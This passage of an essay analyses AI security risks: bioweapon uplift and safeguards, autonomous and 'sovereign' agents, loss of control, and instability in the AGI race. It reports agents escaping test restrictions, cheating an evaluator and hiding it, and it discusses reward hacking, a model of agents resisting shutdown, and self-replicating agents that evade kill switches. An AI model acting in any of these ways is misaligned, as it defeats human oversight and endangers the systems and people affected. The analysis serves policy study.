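Biologists who doubt the danger usually point to tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to write down. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the classic case in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). It showed that even the American and Soviet state programmes struggled to pass on expertise through documents, because much of it lay in teams that had worked together for years. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, attempted biological attacks in the 1990s but killed nobody with them. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists think existing safeguards against AI-designed weapons are sufficient.

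In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio reply that tacit knowledge covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. Someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or in weeks without one. Learning to follow a long protocol in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment is a real barrier but consider basic laboratory skill a weak one, noting that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

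Active Site's trial gives each side some support. More than half of the internet-only novices learned to grow cells within eight weeks, which suggests that basic skills are easier to learn than sceptics assume. But skills that can be learned separately can still be very hard to combine. Only about 6 percent of all participants completed the three core tasks, even though the trial provided a laboratory and materials.

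*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey (2025), also challenges the importance of tacit knowledge. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and it warns that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. The case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes teach themselves difficult practical work. But it involves chemistry rather than biology, and one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

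Much of the disagreement is about which skills an attacker needs. Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. If so, the barrier is already low, and AI mainly helps people choose that route and avoid mistakes. But if every workable route requires expert judgment, AI matters only once it can supply that judgment. The public can't easily settle this, because a detailed answer would be dangerous to publish.

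The sceptics have been more accurate so far, since nonexperts have not carried out the mass-casualty attacks that people have feared for decades. But their argument is weaker than it was in 2024, when they could simply point out that AI couldn't match an expert's judgment. AI can now do so on written troubleshooting questions.

### What developers have found, and what they block

AI companies now test for these dangers before releasing a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice do severe harm.

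*CB Threat Models*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Mythos Preview, describes two thresholds the company uses. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, for which rare expertise is the limiting factor. Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, but rated the risk of catastrophe as "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place.

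One of the tests behind this judgment was another uplift trial. *Section 2*, from the same online summary, reports average scores of 0.27 for people without the model and 0.68 for those who used it as an agent. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, while those using an earlier model, Opus 4.6, made 6.6. This is good evidence that the limits of older models don't last, but it doesn't show that novices could do the work, since a plan with four critical errors would presumably fail.

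In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

Anthropic is assessing its own product, and most readers can't see all of the evidence. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 from outside, called for third-party evaluations and independent risk assessments. This seems right even if Anthropic is completely honest, because a company deciding whether its own product is safe to sell has a conflict of interest.

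Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and protects the model's parameters from theft. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its two newest products share the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

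Filters also block harmless conversations. Suppose that one biology conversation in a million is malicious, and a filter catches 99 percent of those but also blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. The filter would block about 10,000 harmless conversations for every malicious one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The change helps ordinary biologists, but the size of the cut doesn't show how many of the requests it now lets through are dangerous, so its effect on protection is unclear.

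In September, Anthropic reported five cases in which it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). All five involved trained people, not the novices in Mitre's example. Five cases from one company aren't enough to establish who is most dangerous, but they are a reason to measure uplift for people who already have the practical skill. Such people start with a much higher chance of success, so when the probabilities are multiplied, the same help from an AI adds more danger.

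Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stressed that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and that no law required such protection. An attacker blocked by one company can try another's model or wait a few months for an open-weight model to catch up. Gounder, a physician, also pointed to gaps in DNA order screening. Better screening would make materials harder to get whichever model an attacker used. In the second row of the table, cutting the chance of getting materials from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce successes with a perfect mentor from 1 to 0.1 per 100 attempts.

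## AI systems that act as independent agents

Mitre and Predd's fourth problem is an AI that does harm with no person directing it whom the police could arrest. Mitre told the senators that an AGI might have enough autonomy and agency to count as "an independent actor on the global stage". He gave the example of an AGI that is very good at programming, breaks out of the computer system meant to confine it, and then acts across the internet beyond human control.

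Organisations other than states can be actors in world politics. Al-Qaeda was one, and the largest oil companies are too, because governments have to work out what each of them will do. A practical test for an AI is whether knowing its owner's wishes is enough to predict its behaviour. If American officials can predict what an AI will do from what Beijing wants, the AI is a Chinese weapon. An AI becomes an actor in its own right, even without consciousness or legal rights, when it works towards aims its owner doesn't share and has the computers and money to carry on when the owner objects.

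Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue", the usual word for such systems, an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. This is a fair complaint about blame, since saying an agent "went rogue" can make the company that built it sound like a victim. It is a weaker objection to Mitre and Predd's problem, which depends on what a system does and whether anyone can stop it.

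### Four properties that people often confuse

Mitre's account of the problem uses four terms that are easy to run together. Each property can occur without the other three.

| Term | Meaning | Example with none of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Operating without a person's supervision | An unstaffed Antarctic weather station that transmits readings for months |
| Agency | Choosing among possible actions to reach a goal | A planning program that reroutes supplies when a bridge closes, while an officer approves every step |
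| Misalignment | Acting against the intentions of designers or operators | A chatbot that flatters its users because people gave flattering answers higher marks during its training |
| Loss of control | People can no longer correct or shut down the system | A translation model that works as intended, but that a million people have downloaded, so its maker can't withdraw it |

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph treat agency as independent of intelligence and propose to measure and control it directly. If they are right, a government worried about independent AI could restrict models that carry out long plans while still allowing models that answer hard scientific questions.

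Loss of control comes in degrees. *Q&A* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, defines it strictly, as a model departing so far from its authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the results. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mere deviation from bounded and strict loss of control. A headline about "losing control" of an AI could therefore refer to a fault that engineers fix in an afternoon or to a permanent change in who runs the world.

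Mitre's extreme scenario requires all four of these properties at once, but most of them are harmless or even useful by themselves. Businesses pay for autonomy and agency, and a flattering chatbot is mainly a nuisance.

### From delegation to resistance

The argument that all four could come together has four steps:

1. People hand decisions over to AI systems.
2. The systems act with less and less supervision.
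3. Some systems pursue aims that their operators did not intend.
4. Such a system may resist shutdown, because shutdown would defeat its aim.

The step in the argument where organizations hand decisions to AI agents requires only that at least one of them profits from doing so. A cautious bank might refuse, but if its competitors save money by using agents, it will come under pressure to follow. One careless company could be enough to cause an incident.

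People are likely to supervise an agent less if checking its work takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs a minute to check each one. Checking everything would take 33 hours of work a day. If the person checks a random 5 percent, a single harmful action has a 95 percent chance of getting through. A company can have a second AI do the checking, but then it has to trust that AI. CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (March 2026) noted that agents used to finish their tasks quickly with people closely involved, but that long autonomous operations and dealings between agents were becoming more common.

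The step about unintended aims depends on the assumption that training doesn't reliably produce the aims developers intend. Developers reward a model for results they can measure, such as code that passes a test. Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, whether the model writes good code or finds a way to pass with bad code. Researchers call the latter reward hacking. When a system interferes with the process that assigns the reward, they call it reward tampering.

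This assumption has much better support than it did when Mitre testified. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports on agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks. Between May and July, the agents got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Other leading companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also disclosed that agents had escaped during cybersecurity tests and attacked real systems, so carelessness at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

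Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out in August that the incidents arose from artificial tests, and compared the agents to badly behaved small children who don't know right from wrong. The setting matters because hacking the wrong target is less surprising from an agent that is supposed to practise hacking than from a bookkeeping agent. But Hugging Face's computers were real, and confusion about the rules does not easily explain the attempt to hide the cheating. The panel concluded that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal what they do.

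Resistance to shutdown requires the most assumptions. The system has to plan far enough ahead to anticipate shutdown and have some way to prevent it. Its training must also have failed to make it accept being turned off. It could resist without fearing death, simply because shutdown would keep it from achieving its aim. In a simple model, an agent fails at its aim only if people turn it off, and there is a 10 percent chance that they will do so if it cooperates. If it resists, they catch it and turn it off with probability *c*, so resistance improves its chance of success only when *c* is below 10 percent.

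Good monitoring removes most of the advantage an agent gains by resisting replacement. But if the operators are almost certain to replace the agent anyway, resisting improves its chances of staying in operation, even when they will probably catch it. Real systems may never make this calculation, but training that rewards success could still favour resistance.

The 2026 incidents provide much less evidence about this last step. People stopped the activity at OpenAI, and the agents had been working on limited tasks. The UN panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control and warned that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

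### Whom to blame and whom to deter

Governments usually respond to a hostile act by holding someone responsible and threatening punishment if it happens again. How well this works for an AI system depends on who, if anyone, is directing it.

Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI to position its ships and air defences. The AI does exactly what officials ask, and its plans work better than theirs, but after a few years nobody in the ministry can explain them. The AI isn't an independent actor by the earlier test, because it has no aims except the ministry's. The officials who approve the plans are still responsible for them, and a rival can still threaten the ministry. But the threat may not work well. If the rival demands that the ministry undo a provocative move, somebody there has to know which part of the plan caused it and be willing to overrule a system that is usually right.

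Officials in this position would also depend heavily on the AI's supplier. Csernatoni (2026) warns in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* that frontier systems are testing the limits of human oversight while their developers keep considerable power to define the risks. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a gradual loss of control as more likely than an instant one, with models gaining influence across social and economic life. An obedient system could contribute to this gradual loss without having a bad aim or resisting shutdown, so a government that watched only for disobedience would miss the problem.

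A state could also use an AI agent as a deniable proxy. It could order the agent to damage a rival's ports, run it on rented computers in a third country, and claim that it had escaped from a laboratory. The agent would be a weapon and the state would be responsible, but this would be hard to prove. Russia used soldiers without insignia in Crimea in 2014 and at first denied that they were Russian. The incidents of 2026 made a claim of escape more believable, because agents had attacked other companies without orders.

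The victim could announce that it will hold a state responsible for any agent launched from its territory, whatever the state intended. This would discourage states from using agents as proxies and from being careless with them. It might also mean punishing a government for an accident, or for something a criminal did with a downloaded model. A state could also lose control of its own proxy, in which case its denials would be partly true.

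AI systems are hardest to deal with when nobody directs them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes an AI that keeps running after its operator loses interest or disappears, because it can itself obtain the computing power and services it needs. Hu and Rong (2026) think in *Sovereign Agents* that decentralised computer networks make this easier. An agent on such a network could hold its own cryptographic keys, and there might be no one able to override it. Hu and Rong call the result diffused accountability.

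Martin answers that someone owns every agent and is responsible for it, much as parents are for small children. This rule is sensible for the great majority of agents, but it requires a traceable owner. An essay featured in Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) describes cases where there may not be one. One agent might start another, which starts a third, until nobody can connect the last one to a person. Somebody may also have retrained the model or merged it with another developer's. The essay discusses requiring such agents to hold capital. This might deter them from causing harm and provide money to compensate victims, but an agent that ignored the law against hacking would probably ignore this requirement too. The requirement would work best on agents that need to do business with law-abiding firms.

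A government can't imprison an AI agent that no one directs, and a threat to delete the agent can deter it only if it takes threats into account. The government can more easily deter the people and companies that might help it, such as developers who might release it, cloud companies that rent it servers and anyone who takes its money.

The lack of anyone to deter could be especially dangerous for nuclear powers. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, suggests that an AI could deliberately draw two nuclear states into a war. Strategists have worried before about a third party doing this, but they usually imagined a small state, an ally or a terrorist group with something to gain. Intelligence agencies know how to study the motives of such groups, but they would have little idea what an undirected AI was trying to achieve.

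### What players did in Robot Insurgency

In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, a cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players must guess what kind of attacker they face. By the time they learn that autonomous AI agents were responsible, the agents have started taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their motives. Smith and colleagues ran the game four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

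Besides confronting China or seeking its help against a rogue AI, the players considered how to respond if terrorists were responsible. In that case, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably one that included China. They were also more willing to take aggressive action when they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. This is worrying because a real government would probably be just as uncertain in the first few days.

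Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible for the attack. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

They also found large gaps in what the government could do:

- **Selective shutdown.** The players doubted that the government could turn off the riskiest machines without turning off everything. Foreign companies had made many of the machines. Some players thought shutdown switches would have to be physical parts, and two groups discussed the risks to security and civil rights.
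- **Infrastructure.** The players didn't know which systems to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.
- **Analysis of AI.** The government would need to study an unfamiliar model very quickly, trace its origin and decide whether the attack was an accident. Most people with the necessary skills work for private companies.
- **Motives.** The players wanted to know what a rogue agent was after and how they might communicate with it.
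- **A plan.** In the players' view, the United States had neither a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems nor the means to carry one out.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario, but RAND chose the extent of that spread. The gaps in the government's ability to respond are better evidence because they don't depend on that choice. The government would have the same trouble shutting down hijacked delivery vans if the hijackers were human, so it has good reason to work on the problem even if rogue AI never appears.

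Another RAND team had already proposed in July 2025 that governments develop comprehensive emergency response protocols (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*). The real incidents came a year later. A British regulator confirmed that it was monitoring them, and The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents* described its statement as "a signal of attention rather than action".

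### Whether an agent could survive on its own

*Robot Insurgency* assumes that the agents can keep themselves running. CNAS's report *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control* (autumn 2026) is about how agents could do this. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarizes the report's concern as agents that never stop, rather than agents that misbehave during a task.

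According to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI, the report by Hayum, Egan and Withers distinguishes persistent agents from sovereign ones. A persistent agent escapes human control but has a fixed task, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. To be minimally sovereign, an agent must keep its model and computing power running and be able to change its own goals. Five further abilities make it more dangerous: acquiring resources, multiplying, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. CNAS thinks that sovereign agents will be possible soon if they aren't already.

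The agents in the 2026 incidents were at most persistent. They broke into real systems, but nobody has shown that they paid for their own servers for months or abandoned their assigned tasks to pursue survival. An agent can hack a company with a short period of skilled work, but to keep itself running it must avoid, day after day, any mistake that would shut it down.

Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, found in April that many uses of agents were still experimental and that their effectiveness had been rather limited. The summer's incidents have made that judgment out of date for hacking, but unreliability could still limit how long an agent survives. An agent with a 1 percent chance each day of making a fatal mistake, such as losing its server, has only about a 3 percent chance of lasting a year.

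Unreliability protects people much better from a single agent than from a large number of agents that can copy themselves. If each copy also has a 2 percent chance each day of setting up another, the population grows by 1 percent a day on average, or about 38-fold in a year. A population that starts with one copy still has an even chance of dying out. One that starts with 20 would almost certainly last, even though nearly all of the original agents would be gone within a year.

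This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but they all need chips, electricity and a network connection, and people own nearly all of these. If the copies use the same model and rent servers in similar ways, cloud companies that learn to recognise one could remove thousands at once. Shared flaws would help the defenders here, as they would help the attacker in a first cyber strike.

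The owners of the world's computers don't act together, though. A cloud company in one country may ignore a warning from another, and criminals already run software on hijacked machines. Some people might also help an agent on purpose, and an agent with a sponsor doesn't have to escape or earn the money to rent its first computers. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* considers self-sustaining AI inevitable and argues that no regulation will prevent it, including a ban on open-weight models. It suggests that more open-weight models may even be desirable, since people could use them to defend themselves.

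AI agents depend on infrastructure, which is a strong reason to doubt that one could soon overpower a state, but a weaker reason to expect that people could remove every copy. In the near term, an agent that resembles a hard-to-remove computer virus is more plausible than one that acts as a new great power. CNAS's word "irreversible" would fit such an agent if some copies always survived, but the harm would depend on what those copies could do with the few computers they had.

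CNAS recommends a public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group, the coalition that fought the Conficker computer worm in 2009. The coalition blocked the internet addresses that the worm used to receive instructions, so its makers could do little with it. But Conficker remained on large numbers of computers for years, and a sovereign agent wouldn't need instructions from anyone.

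## Instability caused by the race to AGI

The fifth problem, instability, can arise even if nobody ever builds AGI, because governments act on what they believe about a technology and about their rivals. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq partly to remove weapons of mass destruction that it believed Iraq had. American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

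A rival's AI is even harder to assess than its chemical weapons. In RAND's collection with Perry World House, the political scientist Sarah Kreps pointed out that progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters, so governments can't assess it by counting weapons, as they can with missiles. Companies also do most of the work, and a government may struggle to judge how close even its own country is to AGI.

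### Arms races, preventive attacks and accidents

In an arms race, each state builds up because the other does. Kreps explained this through the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself can make another feel less safe. An arms race wastes money and encourages carelessness, but it can continue for decades without a war, as the one between the United States and the Soviet Union did.

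A state launches a preventive attack because a rival is likely to be stronger later, whereas it launches a preemptive attack because it thinks the rival is about to strike. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, who later co-wrote RAND's Rideout strategy, listed possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies, AI models and researchers. The methods range from missile strikes and assassination to sabotage so subtle that the victim may not notice it.

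A crisis can also escalate by mistake. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warned of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides would react to each other and do serious damage before any commander understood what was happening. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. That evidence comes from wars that people started, usually with hours or days to think, so it is less reassuring about automated forces. But a flash war requires governments to let machines fire without approval, and they can refuse.

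These dangers need different remedies. Limiting new data centres might slow an arms race, but it wouldn't stop two air defence systems from misreading each other. A hotline would do little to stop a government that has calmly decided to attack, though it might help in a crisis that nobody wants.

### When a preventive attack looks worthwhile

A simple model shows how much a decision to attack depends on belief. Let *s* be the chance that the attack works, and *p* the chance, as the attacker sees it, that the rival will otherwise gain a decisive lead. Let *L* be the attacker's loss if that happens, and *c* the cost of attacking. The state attacks if

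*s* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the loss the state expects to avoid. If *s* = 0.5, *L* = 100 and *c* = 20, the state attacks when *p* is above 20 / (0.5 × 100), or 0.4. The table shows how this threshold changes.

| Situation | *s* | *L* | *c* | Attacks if *p* is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Leaders think losing would be twice as bad | 0.5 | 200 | 20 | 0.2 |
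| The rival protects its AI projects better | 0.25 | 100 | 20 | 0.8 |
| The rival would retaliate heavily | 0.5 | 100 | 60 | Never |
| A cheap covert attack that will probably fail | 0.05 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A government that puts *p* at 0.3 holds back in the starting case but attacks in the second because its leaders have become more afraid of losing, even though they have learned nothing new about their rival's progress. Mueller therefore advises a leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. The US government would find this advice hard to follow, because AI companies influence public expectations much more than it does and have strong reasons to impress investors.

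The last row reflects another of Mueller's points, that a state has little reason not to try an attack that involves almost no expense or risk, even if the chance of success is tiny. Bribing an engineer or corrupting some training data might be such an attack, especially if the attacker expects to stay hidden.

Mueller's three approaches to discouraging attacks each change one variable in the model. A country can protect its AI projects, which lowers *s*, or threaten to retaliate, which raises *c*. It can also reassure its rival that losing the race would not be a disaster, which lowers *L*.

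The model treats a successful attack as permanent, but sabotage may only delay the rival. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more effort into a secret nuclear programme. If there is an even chance that the rival will recover and gain its lead anyway, the attack prevents only half as much harm on average, and the threshold in the starting case doubles to 0.8.

It also has only one decision-maker. A rival that expects an attack may strike first, and fear of this may make both sides more eager to act. How much an attacker stands to lose depends on how the victim responds, which depends on whether the victim can identify the attacker.

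States also have alternatives to attacking, such as negotiating or waiting for better intelligence. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. An attack on American laboratories would destroy the research that China hoped to copy.

The model's variables can also change together. *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Mueller, 2025) recognised that uncertainty may strengthen or weaken the pressure to act. A government that can't see inside its rival's laboratories may fear the worst, but it won't know which buildings to attack.

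The country that wins the race might also be tempted to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash asked whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves, as well as to deny them to rivals. A state with the only AGI could use the same reasoning to justify sabotaging everyone else's projects.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to think the race is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then China has as much to fear from losing as the United States does. An American lead would then give China a strong reason to attack.

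### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND's Two Moonshots game shows how people might make these judgments under pressure. In the game, China aims to reach AGI within a year. An American company then says it has already done so and asks for direct government support.

Players in the six runs that Predd, Chessen and Smith reported on had to decide whether to believe either claim. A company that wants government help has a reason to exaggerate, and a one-year deadline may be only an ambition. The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage.

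Players who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed America up, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Players with the same briefing recommended nearly opposite policies, mainly because they disagreed about the model's *L*.

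Many players also responded to the Chinese programme by proposing more investment, looser energy regulations and access to classified data for American laboratories. An announcement could therefore speed up an arms race even if the programme later failed. The game provides weaker evidence about preventive attacks, because the players advised only the American side and nobody made decisions for China.

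### How shared risks change the game

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, modelled both sides. Root's first game is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, an approach that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also took. In such a game, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here are some invented payoffs, with America's first:

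| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---:|---:|
| **US cooperates** | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| **US sabotages** | 12, 2 | 5, 5 |

America does better by sabotaging whatever China does, getting 12 instead of 10 if China cooperates and 5 instead of 2 if China sabotages. The same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 5, when they could have had 10 by cooperating. Root likewise found that the equilibrium was mutual sabotage, although mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

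Root then added wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each made the rivalry worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation by letting players punish cheats. A plausible explanation is that a breakthrough could end the contest, leaving the loser no later round in which to retaliate.

Cooperation became possible when Root included risks that both countries share, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI. In the invented example, suppose each country that chooses sabotage also imposes a loss of *D* on both countries, because hurried, secret projects are more likely to leak or escape control.

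- If *D* is below 2, sabotage is still the better choice whatever the other side does.
- If *D* is between 2 and 3, each country does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on trust.
- If *D* is above 3, cooperation is always better.

Two governments can therefore have good reason to cooperate even if they don't like each other, as long as the shared danger is large enough and both believe in it. A government that dismissed misalignment as hype would act as if *D* were close to zero, so better evidence about the risks, especially evidence that both governments accept, could do more for stability than appeals to goodwill. However, Root treats each country as a single player, and an American president who chose to cooperate would still have to get several competing companies to do the same.

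### Whether speed or uncertainty is more dangerous

The RAND and Perry World House collection includes conflicting views on what makes the race dangerous. Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what anybody else has, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. AGI might then help governments avoid war by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

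Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the Soviet Union had the bomb by 1949, so most of those crises came after both sides had it. Uncertainty might likewise continue after AGI arrives. Kreps also assumes that governments can see how well their rivals' models perform. That is harder when companies keep their strongest models unreleased, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the models that found the cryptographic flaws.

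Brundage considers speed the main danger, because companies that fear losing cut corners. In 2023, companies sometimes held new models back for many months, but by mid-2025 outsiders often had only days or weeks to test them. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. The Cold War rivals had years to develop the ideas and diplomacy that kept them from fighting, but Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

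Some of this disagreement comes from different forecasts. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, and Brundage expected AI to outdo people at almost all economically valuable computer work by the end of 2027. Forecasts made in late 2026 are much closer to Brundage's. If they are right, there won't be the long period of uncertainty that Kreps fears, and there will be little time to build the openness that Kreps wants.

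Fearon doubts that losing the race would be as disastrous as both sides seem to fear. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win such an auction if it cares more about the outcome. Even a huge economic lead from AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. Fearon concludes that the first two of Mitre and Predd's problems, wonder weapons and systemic shifts, don't justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks.

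This is the best argument in the collection for a lower value of *L*, provided that AGI can't reliably disarm a nuclear power. But it can prevent an attack only if leaders believe it. Some of the ways Fearon suggests a country might preserve its deterrent are also alarming, such as hiding small nuclear weapons inside the rival's territory. Fearon admits that efforts to restore deterrence could create dangers of their own, and a government that found a foreign bomb in one of its cities would be unlikely to feel safer.

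Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and run through the whole economy. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for instance by requiring special chips or digital watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets.

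A state could cheat by leaving the watermark off, so the scheme would need a way to find unmarked military systems. Brundage is more hopeful about verification because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors might therefore account for most of the world's computing power without reading every model's code. But they would still need to find out how the chips are being used, and Brundage concedes that they probably can't distinguish military from civilian use by outside signals alone. His approach is more promising for checking shared safety and security standards than for limiting military AI.

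### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that the threat of attack can itself keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. The argument has four steps:

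1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate every other state.
2. Its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or fails, because a superintelligence that escaped its control would threaten them too.
3. They will therefore sabotage the project before it is finished, secretly if they can and by physically attacking data centres if they must.
4. Every state can foresee this, so none will dare to try for a monopoly.

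IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that threats of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence on its own. The recommendation is to try to make this standoff more stable, so that the United States and China improve their AI slowly and safely together. Someone could accept the prediction and still think it foolish to encourage the threats.

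*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. One is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a good objection to a campaign of air strikes but a weaker one to covert sabotage, since spoiling a single important training run might cause a long delay.

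The objection about intelligence-gathering is harder to answer. There is no obvious point in the development of superintelligence at which a rival should attack, and spies are unlikely to learn enough about its progress to justify starting a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that such progress is much harder to observe than MAIM assumes. A state that attacked too early might start a war over an ordinary product, while one that waited too long might face a rival able to block the attack. The prospect of being able to block an attack also gives each side a reason to hide its work and finish quickly, which MAIM is supposed to deter.

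Mazarr's most serious criticism is that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". During the Cold War, each side could safely wait because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate, but under MAIM a state that waits may lose its only chance to act.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since published a response to critics. The original argument also partly answers the charge that MAIM is provocative. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, predicts that MAIM will become "the default regime" as states recognise the danger. If governments are going to threaten sabotage anyway, it would be safer for them to agree on what would provoke it than to improvise in a crisis. This is a reasonable defence of planning for MAIM, but it doesn't explain how states would know when a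 rival has crossed the agreed line.

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, aims to make attacks less tempting. It starts with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its AI industry and wider society more resilient. For example, it could disperse and harden data centres and prepare essential services to run during a cyberattack. In the preventive attack model, resilience lowers *s*, and staying level with a rival lowers *p*.

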